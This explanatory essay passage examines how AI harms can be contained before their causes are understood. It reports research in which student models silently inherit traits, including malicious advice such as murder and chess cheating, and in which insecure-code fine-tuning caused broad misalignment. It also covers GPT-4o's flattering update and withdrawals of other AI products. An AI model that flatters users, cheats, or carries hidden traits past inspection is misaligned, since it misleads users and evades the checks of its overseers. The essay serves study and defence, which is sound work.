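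Researchers can still compare one kind of exposure with another. A company could give an update to a randomly chosen half of its users a month before the rest, then compare the two groups' health, much as Snow compared the customers of two water companies. Parikh and colleagues point out that a new regulation or a change in a chatbot's safety filters can serve as a natural experiment. Italy's 2023 block on ChatGPT was one such sudden change. Comparing two versions can show that one does more harm than the other, but it cannot reveal a harm that both cause equally.

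## Laboratory experiments on traits that spread between models

In a laboratory, researchers can create an unexposed group, which is hard to find elsewhere. They can fine-tune two copies of the same language model on data that differ in only one respect, then compare the two models. Such experiments have found that a model can acquire a trait from training data that show no visible sign of it.

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights of an already trained model for a purpose such as answering customers politely, using a short round of training on a small set of examples. People can write the examples, but it is cheaper to have another model generate them. In this method, which engineers call distillation, the model that generates the examples is the teacher and the model that trains on them is the student.

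### Owls in the numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), which *Nature* published in revised form in April 2026. They instructed one copy of GPT-4.1 (the teacher) to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered out any reference to owls, then fine-tuned a second copy (the student), which had never received the instruction, on the remaining numbers. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students trained this way named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time.

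The main control was a student trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite. This student gave the same answer only 12% of the time. Both students had the same kind of fine-tuning, so training on numbers alone could not explain the difference. The trait also spread through computer code.

The team then used a teacher that gave harmful answers and removed numbers with negative associations from its output. The student still became harmful. It told a user who was fed up with her husband, "The best solution is to murder him in his sleep," which Live Science used as the title of its article.

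The effect mostly appeared when the teacher and student came from the same starting model. For example, numbers generated by GPT-4.1 did not pass a preference for owls to Alibaba's Qwen model.

### Why the starting model matters

Cloud's team also demonstrated the effect in a small network that recognises digits, and *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) used the same design. The network has ten outputs for the ten digits and a few extra outputs that don't correspond to anything. As the teacher learns to recognise digits, its extra outputs shift as a side effect. A student with the same initial weights as the teacher then trains on images of random noise to match only those extra outputs. The student ends up recognising digits well above chance, even though it was never trained on a picture of one.

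Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. In simplified form, let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J describe how much each weight affects the output on one training example. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ. Training reduces the difference by moving the student's weights a small step, ηJᵀJΔ, where η sets the size of the step. Multiplying that step by Δ shows whether it goes in the teacher's direction:

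Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so the training step cannot move the student away from the teacher, whether the example is a poem or a list of numbers. This guarantee would not hold if the two models had started from different weights, because the same weight could have a different function in each.

The theorem covers one small step. As Madl points out, it establishes that a trait can transfer but not how strongly.

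### Replications and counter-results

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) at the University of Zurich repeated the animal experiment with models that anyone can download, in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They confirmed the effect but found that it varied widely by trait and model. After training on numbers from a teacher told to favour Donald Trump, a Qwen student mentioned him in about 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with 0.06% for the control. But Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favoured those animals. Ministral showed almost no effect with any trait.

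Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small add-on while leaving the original weights unchanged. In their tests, the trait transferred best with a medium-sized add-on and did not transfer when they retrained every weight. Transfer also depended on the standing instruction that comes before a user's question. One student model mentioned wolves in about 50% of its answers when this instruction was the same as in training and in 13% when it was blank, compared with 9% before fine-tuning.

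The claim about LoRA was too strong. Retraining every weight also passes on the trait, given a well-chosen step size and up to a million examples instead of ten thousand. The claim that transfer depends on context has held up better.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanism for how the animal preferences spread. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, and training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activity in nearly the same direction. When the researchers cancelled the shift in the teacher while it generated the numbers, the student picked up almost none of the preference. Different models represent the same idea by different directions, which would explain why transfer between them usually fails.

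That mechanism may not explain more complicated traits. In Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), *Beyond Owls*, the teacher was good at counting letters, and the student was trained on its answers to unrelated questions. This training raised the student's letter-counting accuracy from 27% to 60%, while the best single shift in activity that the researchers could find raised it only to 49%.

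In a second experiment, a teacher model learned to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on its number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts, and never when the name was a man's. In a third experiment, the teacher cheated at computer chess. Its student tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model. Both students trained on their teachers' probabilities for each next piece of text, which contain more information than the numbers alone, so these results may overstate what ordinary copied text can transmit.

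A trait can also pass from one student to the next. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained chains of ten students, each on numbers generated by the model before it. The original teachers mentioned owls in every answer about animals, the first students in 56% and the tenth in 21%. The researchers had chosen two of the three chains because more of their teachers' output passed the filter, so a typical chain might lose the trait sooner. With a blank standing instruction, the tenth students never mentioned owls, but measurements of their internal activity still showed the shift towards owls.

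### Insecure code and broadly harmful answers

Unlike the harmless-looking data in the number experiments, the training data in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) had an obvious fault. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with code that contained security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that in the team's controls, training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as teaching material, so the security holes alone were not enough to cause it. When the team published in February 2025, it knew which training data produced the effect but not what had changed inside the model.

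Four months later, OpenAI researchers Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) proposed an internal cause in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They first showed that fine-tuning a model on bad advice about health, law or car repair had the same effect as fine-tuning it on insecure code. A model fine-tuned on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. The researchers then used software that separates a model's internal activity into many simpler patterns, called features, and compared the features before and after fine-tuning.

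The internal feature that stood out in OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) responds most strongly, in ordinary text, to quotations from morally questionable characters. When the researchers strengthened it in a normal model, the answers became malicious. Weakening it in a misaligned model reduced the bad behaviour. This is good evidence that the feature is a cause of the behaviour, because the researchers changed it directly and the answers changed in both directions.

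Later work supports this account but complicates it. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four other models and traced them to web texts about villains and domination. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some other features weaken and that restoring them also improves the answers. According to *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026), it is still unclear whether a villainous persona fully explains the behaviour.

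The paper that explained the misalignment also reported a remedy that did not depend on the explanation. Fine-tuning the misaligned model on just 120 examples of secure code reduced its measured misalignment to zero. Anyone who knew only that insecure code had caused the problem could have tried secure code in February. The explanation was useful for detection, because the feature's activation sometimes rose before tests of the model's answers revealed a problem. That supports studying model internals, though not waiting to understand them before attempting a repair.

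A remedy for subliminal learning also works without knowledge of the trait. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) penalised the student model for drifting from its original behaviour early in training, then gradually removed the penalty. When students trained on number data, this reduced the average rise in the probability of naming the teacher's preferred animal from 3.0 percentage points to 0.2. When students trained on worked maths problems, they kept nearly all of their improvement in maths, but about a quarter of the animal effect remained.

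### Judging data by content or by origin

Someone who inspected the number sequences would have approved them. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a biased teacher's sequences from a neutral teacher's. Given one of each, it would pick the right one about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Ordinary prose can also pass a trait from one model to another. In Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, a teacher model told to love dolphins paraphrased sentences on other subjects, and another model checked that each paraphrase kept the original meaning. A student model trained on the paraphrases showed a 19 percentage point increase in its preference for dolphins. The increase was 18 points even when the sentences insulted dolphins. The effect was weak or not clearly present for three of the five animals tested.

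Someone inspecting training data can also find a fault and underestimate its effects. A programmer who noticed the security holes in Betley's data would have expected a model trained on it to write insecure code, and might have accepted that risk.

More sophisticated inspection may do better. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, fine-tune one model separately on several data sets from the same teacher, then look for a change in the weights that is nearly identical every time. A hidden trait should stay much the same across data sets, since only useful skills vary with the task. The method recovered animal preferences without any information about what to look for. But it requires several data sets known to come from one teacher, so someone must have recorded their source.

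A rule based on where a model or its training data came from can work even if nobody can see the trait, much as Ragusa isolated travellers from places with plague whether or not they looked ill. Cloud and colleagues suggest that safety checks may need to cover these origins. Madl reaches a similar conclusion about a tendency to agree with users, which passed to student models undetected by any of the four checks he tried. The burden of such a rule depends on how strict it is.

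| Rule for training data | Main cost | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Use nothing that a model wrote | Gives up distillation and much recent text | Nobody can reliably identify all such text |
| Use no teacher built on the student's starting model | A company cannot train on its own models' output | Some traits cross between models |
| Use only teachers that have passed safety tests | Testing every teacher | Tests may miss the trait |
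| Record every source and withdraw data from a faulty one | Record-keeping and retraining | Acts only after someone finds the fault |

The first rule would exclude a great deal of training data. Vo and colleagues describe how developers generate training texts in bulk, refine models on their own output and collect web pages that increasingly contain machine-written text. If Holzwarth and colleagues are right about AI-assisted writing, a strict ban would also exclude most recent biomedical papers. Most of those papers do not identify the model used, so a company could not apply a narrower ban to them either.

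Choosing a teacher with a different starting model from the student's is cheaper and should stop most of the transfer through numbers. However, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites transfer between different models when the teacher answers a broad range of questions. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) produced such effects without having a teacher write anything. From an existing collection of paired good and bad answers, they kept the pairs that fitted a target behaviour slightly better than the rest. Each pair contributed very little, but together they could make a model reply in Spanish although none of the text was Spanish. Effects of this kind also carried over to other families of models. Records of training data would therefore have to show who selected the answers and how, as well as who wrote them.

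Keeping records of where training data came from probably gives the most benefit for the effort, because a company can start before it knows of any fault. Suppose it releases four models a year, each partly trained on its predecessor's output, and takes a year to discover that the first was faulty. With records, it could tell that the next four models need checking and which data to remove before retraining them. Without records, it would have to suspect every model it had trained since the first.

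Records cannot show the original fault, so someone still has to find it by testing. But a model, unlike a microbe, may behave differently when tested. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student model can acquire a related trait more strongly than the teacher's trait, so testers may also look for the wrong thing.

### From favourite animals to real harm

For these experiments, researchers chose traits that were easy to measure and usually trained models on much purer data than a company would use. In the number studies, every example came from a teacher with the trait. Wang and colleagues found that mixing correct answers into the bad ones could reduce the misalignment. When they used bad advice written by people instead of by a model, broad misalignment appeared only if the trained model had become slightly incoherent or was slightly misaligned to begin with.

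None of the experiments measured harm to people, so they cannot show how often hidden transfer causes it. A slight preference for one politician could plausibly do diffuse harm if it passed into a widely used chatbot, because each answer would look ordinary. To look for such a case, researchers would need to know which commercial models were trained on which others' output. They could then compare models descended from a biased one with similar models that were not, and survey the users of each.

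## What happened when AI systems were withdrawn or restricted

Companies and governments have sometimes withdrawn an AI system or limited who could use it. Each time, they changed the exposure of many people at once, so someone could have checked whether a suspected harm became less common, but usually nobody did. The best measurements concern stock prices and computer programmers, and hardly any exist for the chatbot harms that worry people most.

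### Four days of flattery

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update did well before release on offline evaluations (fixed sets of test questions), and a small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good results and released the update.

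The trial with users was unlikely to catch this fault. It measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use, and people tend to give good ratings to a model that flatters them. A harmful product can pass even a well-run comparison if the harmful behavior raises its score. To catch this fault, OpenAI would have needed to measure something other than approval, such as whether people made worse decisions after asking the model for advice.

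Users complained, and by Sunday OpenAI's staff could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI afterwards attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. On 2 May it gave a more detailed but still tentative explanation. During part of the training, the model writes replies, several "reward signals" score them, and high-scoring kinds of reply become more likely. The update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

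An invented example shows how that could happen. An honest reply scores 7 on the main signal and 5 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. Training on the main signal alone favours the honest reply. If users' ratings count for a quarter of the total, the honest reply scores 6.5 and the flattering one 6.75, so training favours the flattering reply.

The staff could contain the problem without this explanation because they knew which update had come just before the complaints and still had the old model. But OpenAI published no figures on how many people the update had harmed. The rollback also left the earlier version of GPT-4o in place, and GPT-4o is the model that doctors and researchers most suspect in chatbot-linked delusions. People noticed the sudden change in four days, but they were already used to any milder tendency to flatter that GPT-4o had before the update.

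### Retiring GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. So many paying customers objected that it reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that some people had become attached to the model, which was known for its people-pleasing responses.

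On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models now offered the warmth people had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It did not say that the model was dangerous. If the 0.1% is of 800 million people, it amounts to 800,000. The share was higher among users who could choose the model, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers. If one user in twenty paid, the share among them would be 2%.

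TechRadar reported that many of the remaining users were angry. In *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described people trying to recreate the model for themselves. The retirement also did not end all exposure to GPT-4o, because the model remained available through the API, the service that lets outside developers build OpenAI's models into their own software, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

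Nobody seems to have published a study of how these users fared afterwards. OpenAI could have tested the effect by retiring the model a month early for a randomly chosen half of them. It also retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March, so chances to run such a test come often.

### Pausing the stock market

The stock market provides better evidence on acting before anyone has explained a harm. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, in what became known as the Flash Crash. According to the official report, quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, it began when an investment company started an automated program at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading, regardless of price, so it sold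 faster when other traders bought and sold more.

By 2:45 hardly any buyers were left. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange then paused trading in the contract for five seconds, after which the price steadied and began to recover. The safeguard did not require anyone to know why prices were falling, because it paused trading whenever a chain of waiting orders would have pushed the price outside a preset range.

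Many individual shares kept falling. Over twenty minutes, investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% above or below those of moments earlier. On 10 June the SEC (2010), which regulates American stock markets, approved a similar safeguard for shares in the S&P 500. If a share's price moved by 10% within five minutes, every exchange had to stop trading it for five minutes. In September the SEC (2010) extended the rule to the Russell 1000, a longer list of large companies.

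The *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, from the futures regulator, the CFTC, dates the final report on the crash to 30 September. The SEC had approved the trading pauses 35 days after the crash, while the full explanation took 147 days. Regulators had some information when the pauses were approved, because their staff had published preliminary findings on 18 May. But a pause could help whether the cause was a faulty program, a typing error or a panic, and it delayed investors by only five minutes. The SEC also approved the pauses as a pilot, which made them easier to change.

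It did need changing, because mistaken trades had set off some of the pauses, as the SEC's *Investor Bulletin* explains. From April 2013 a new rule blocked trades outside a price band and paused a share only if its price did not move back within 15 seconds. But on 24 August 2015 there were still 1,278 halts in 327 exchange-traded products, which are funds that trade like shares. A preliminary SEC study found that trading rules had made the turmoil worse, according to The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*.

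Researchers disagree about whether trading pauses calm markets. *How Effective are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2017) compared American pauses from 2010 to 2014 with similar price swings before the pause rule existed. It found that pauses interrupted runaway prices but temporarily made prices more volatile and trading more expensive. *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses* (Kasahara and Yamada, 2026) objects that markets may have changed in other ways between the two periods.

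Kasahara and Yamada studied Tokyo, where trading in a share pauses when its price moves by a fixed number of yen. If the limit is 30 yen, a 1,000-yen share has to move 3% to cause a pause, but a 1,400-yen share only about 2%. Similar percentage moves therefore pause some shares and not others, partly by accident. They found that pauses reduced volatility, though less so for volatile shares that had recently been falling, especially when the whole market was down. Their comparison is the more convincing one, but most Tokyo pauses happen when the market opens and can end as soon as balancing orders arrive, so the result may not apply to America's five-minute pauses.

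A 10% fall in price is an obvious trigger for halting trading because everyone can see it, but nobody has a comparable measure for a slow loss of judgment among chatbot users. To pause a model automatically for such a diffuse harm, a company would have to choose a measure in advance, such as the share of replies that endorse a delusion, and set the level at which it would roll the model back.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

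On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, saying that OpenAI had no lawful basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models. ChatGPT became available again in late April, after OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns.

Economists saw a natural experiment, because Italian programmers had suddenly lost a tool that programmers in nearby countries kept. They used a method called difference-in-differences:

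effect of the block = change in Italy − change in the other countries

Within weeks of Italy's ChatGPT ban, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) reported in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* that Italian programmers' output had fallen by about 50% in the first two working days. Their comparison with other countries cancels out anything that affected programming equally in all of them, such as Easter.

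That number referred only to the chance that a programmer affiliated with a company or other organisation would release a finished version of software. This chance fell by about 1.2 percentage points from a usual level of 2.4%, but these programmers' total activity did not fall. Kreitmeir and Raschky looked at four measures in each of two groups, and only this one of the eight results showed a clear change. Even if the block had no effect and the eight results were independent, there would be a 34% chance that at least one would pass the usual test of statistical significance.

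*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), a study of more than 36,000 people, replaced a smaller paper from a year earlier. It found that losing access to ChatGPT had no overall effect on output. In the first two working days without it, less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes. ChatGPT's mistakes may have been slowing beginners down, or it may have been distracting them.

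Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, found almost the opposite. They followed 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the block to four weeks after it. Productivity fell by 6.4% when Italians lost ChatGPT, and novices had gained the most from having it. Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days is too short to judge software projects that take weeks. That is reasonable, but a longer period also leaves more room for unrelated differences between countries, such as Italy's public holiday on 25 April, which France does not have.

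Some people also got around the block, as travellers had got around the cordons. In the 2023 paper, Italian searches for VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale on the first working day. Use of hard-to-block connections to Tor, a network that hides where a user is, rose by about 10% that week.

When some people get round a restriction, the average effect understates the effect on those who lost access. If 40% of the programmers had been using ChatGPT and a quarter of those got round the block, only 30% would have lost access. An average fall of 6.4% across all the programmers would then mean an average fall of about 21% among those who lost access. Bonabi and colleagues think few programmers got round the block, but workarounds would also dilute the measured effect in any study of harm.

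These studies show how a month without ChatGPT affected programmers' work. They did not test whether the block protected anyone's privacy, which was its purpose, or whether it changed anyone's mental health.

### Age limits on companion chatbots

Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for people under 18 by 25 November, starting with a limit of two hours a day. The announcement came a year after a Florida mother sued over her son's suicide. Character.AI cited regulators' questions about how such chats might affect teenagers even when its content filters worked, so it acted on a possible harm without claiming to know the mechanism.

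As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published results on whether the teenagers who lost access to Character.AI became less depressed, lonely or suicidal. A drop in teenage use of the service would not show whether they did, because teenagers could move to another chatbot or give a false age.

Checking ages is also difficult. OpenAI has introduced software that predicts which ChatGPT users are under 18. A hypothetical service has 10 million users, 1 million of them under 18. If its software correctly identified 80% of the minors and mistook 5% of the adults for minors, it would restrict 800,000 minors and 450,000 adults, and miss 200,000 minors.

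The cut-off at 18 would allow a fairly good study of whether open-ended chats do harm. People aged 17 years and 10 months are much like people aged 18 years and 2 months, but only the older group may use the chats. If the chats do harm, researchers might find a small rise in symptoms soon after users turn 18. Other changes around that birthday, such as leaving school, could also affect symptoms, so researchers would have to make the same comparison among people who had never used the service. The study would not detect a harm that takes years to develop.

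### Deepfakes before and after new rules

Deepfakes are harder to restrict because many of the programs that make them are free to copy. Abraham and colleagues studied 296 deepfake incidents in the AI Incident Database between March 2017 and September 2025. Nobody knows how many people make deepfakes, so the researchers used the popularity of eight programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, as a rough denominator. They also adjusted for how often people searched for "deepfake" on Google. They called what remained "risk" and measured it in standard deviations (σ), a unit based on how much the monthly figures usually vary.

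In the study's main analysis, risk rose in March 2022 and stayed higher for the remaining 43 months. The date is uncertain, since other versions of the analysis put the main rise anywhere from September 2021 to January 2023. The study links the rise to the release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion, but elsewhere it says that Roop set off a surge in 2023. The rise also may not have lasted. When the period was divided more finely, risk was back near its average from February 2025, although incidents were more frequent than ever because the programs had become much more popular.

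They then compared average risk in the three months before and the three months after each of 22 laws, company policies and international agreements. The table shows four of them. The p-values allow for the number of comparisons, and a value below 0.05 usually counts as statistically significant.

| Event | Date | Change in risk | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's contest to detect deepfakes | December 2019 | +1.77σ | 0.006 |
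| TikTok's policy update | August 2020 | −1.78σ | 0.002 |
| Bletchley Declaration, a statement by governments on AI safety | November 2023 | +0.44σ | 0.288 |
| EU AI Act enters into force | August 2024 | +0.29σ | 0.068 |

Abraham and colleagues conclude that TikTok's policy reduced risk because the company controlled a platform where deepfakes spread, while the later frameworks could not reach the anonymous people making them.

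The TikTok result is weak evidence. Around 2020 the database gained 0.2 or 0.3 deepfake incidents a month, so there was probably about one in each three-month period. If the average rate stayed at 0.3 a month, about a quarter of such comparisons would still find at least one incident before a policy and none after it. The finer analysis also dates the fall in risk to July 2020, a month before the policy, and links it to the COVID-19 pandemic.

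The Facebook result is another reason for doubt. If the fall in risk after TikTok's policy shows that the policy worked, the equally large rise after Facebook's contest should show that trying to detect deepfakes made them worse. Abraham and colleagues suggest that the contest may have helped people find ways to evade detection, but risk had been unusually low just before the contest, and unusually low figures tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

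Before-and-after comparisons are often hard to interpret because other events happen at about the same time, long-term trends continue, and a new policy can change how many incidents journalists report. A comparison group helps with all three problems. The economists could compare Italy with France, but Abraham and colleagues had no matching record of deepfakes on a platform without TikTok's policy, and they call their results descriptive.

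The lack of benefit from later frameworks is also inconclusive, because the Bletchley Declaration did not require anyone to act on deepfakes and few of the EU AI Act's obligations applied in its first three months.

### Chokepoints and open models

Abraham and colleagues argue that containment needs a chokepoint, such as the cloud companies that rent out computing power, the companies that sell access to models, or the platforms that host the results. This argument about control is more persuasive than the statistics. When one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the company immediately suspended all its self-driving operations, which it could do because it owned the cars. But people had copied the deepfake programs thousands of times before governments had any rules for them, and no company can recall the copies.

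In April 2025, OpenAI replaced a faulty ChatGPT model for everyone in about a day. It could do this because every conversation ran through the company, but the same control had let it send the faulty update to everyone almost as quickly.

Nobody has that control over an openly released model, because anyone can download its weights and run it. If such a model turned out to encourage delusions, its developer could publish a repaired version, but each person or company running the old one would have to choose to switch. The users most attached to the old model would have the least reason to do so. The developer also has no central record of conversations that could reveal the problem.

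Developers therefore have full control over an open model only before release, so it makes sense to test it longer and to release it first to a limited group through the company's own servers. After release, if most people use the model through a few apps and hosting companies, persuading those providers to switch would still remove most of the exposure, though it would do little about people who deliberately seek out the old version.

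Open models are also easier to investigate. Outside researchers can keep an exact copy and test it years later, as they did when they repeated the subliminal learning experiments, whereas a company can withdraw a model that runs only on its servers before anyone has studied it. People who rely on a downloaded copy also can't suddenly lose access to it.

### The four conditions applied

The examples of quarantine and sanitation suggested four criteria for a measure taken before anyone understands the mechanism of harm. It should block the actual route of harm, people should comply with it, its outcomes should be comparable with outcomes without it, and it should be reversible. The AI withdrawals and restrictions met the reversibility criterion best and the comparison criterion worst.

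| Measure | Blocked the route? | Compliance | Comparison | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o rollback, 2025 | Yes for the update, but the older model stayed | Automatic | None published on users' health | Yes |
| GPT-4o retirement, 2026 | In ChatGPT, but not the API | Automatic, though some users sought substitutes | None published on users' health | Yes, as in August 2025 |
| Share-trading pauses, 2010 | Partly | Automatic on all US exchanges | Several studies, which disagree | Yes, it began as a pilot |
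| Italy's block, 2023 | Partly | Some people got round it | Good for programmers' output, none for privacy | Yes, it ended within a month |
| Character.AI's age limit, 2025 | Unknown | Depends on age checks | None apparent | Yes |
| TikTok's policy, 2020 | At most on TikTok | Depends on enforcement | Before and after only | Yes |

Compliance was easiest where one organisation could change the system directly. Wherever compliance depended on people voluntarily giving something up, some of them looked for another way to get it.

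### The costs of withdrawal and delay

Withdrawing a system takes its benefits away from everyone, including people it never harmed. Italy's block may have reduced programmers' output by several per cent for a month. The loss could matter more to someone who uses a chatbot to understand a diagnosis or cope with loneliness, as some of the Danish patients did.

The distress of users who lost GPT-4o was a real harm, but it does not show whether the model was good for them. Someone who could not bear to lose it may have been getting valuable support, or may have been growing dependent on it and neglecting other people. A sudden withdrawal could hurt them in either case.

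Withdrawing a model is harder on users the longer they have had it. OpenAI rolled back the April 2025 update to GPT-4o after four days, when hardly anyone had had time to depend on the new version. By the time it retired GPT-4o in February 2026, 21 months after release, some people had organised part of their lives around the model. A company that waits for better evidence may therefore find a model harder to withdraw once it has that evidence.

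Suppose, using invented numbers, that 800,000 people use an old model every day. Withdrawing it would seriously distress 1% of them, or 8,000 people, once, while keeping it would seriously harm 0.1%, or 800 people, every month. If these harms are equally bad, withdrawal does less harm only if the company would otherwise have kept the model for more than ten months. If better preparation halved the distress, the threshold would fall to five months. OpenAI had not published either of the real rates when it retired GPT-4o.

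People who lose a model are also more visible than people harmed by one. They know what they have lost and can complain the same day, as GPT-4o's users did in August 2025. Someone whose illness was made worse by a chatbot may not realize that the chatbot contributed, and a person in the middle of a delusion may even defend it. A company that responds mainly to complaints will therefore tend to keep a harmful model too long.

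Companies can avoid some of the distress. OpenAI gave users two weeks' notice in 2026, and Character.AI reduced teenagers' chat time before ending it. A company could also tell attached users early, help them save their conversations, and offer a replacement with a similar tone that does not endorse delusions. Waiting two weeks would make no sense for a sudden fault like the flattering update, because people had barely begun to depend on the new version and the old one was ready to use.
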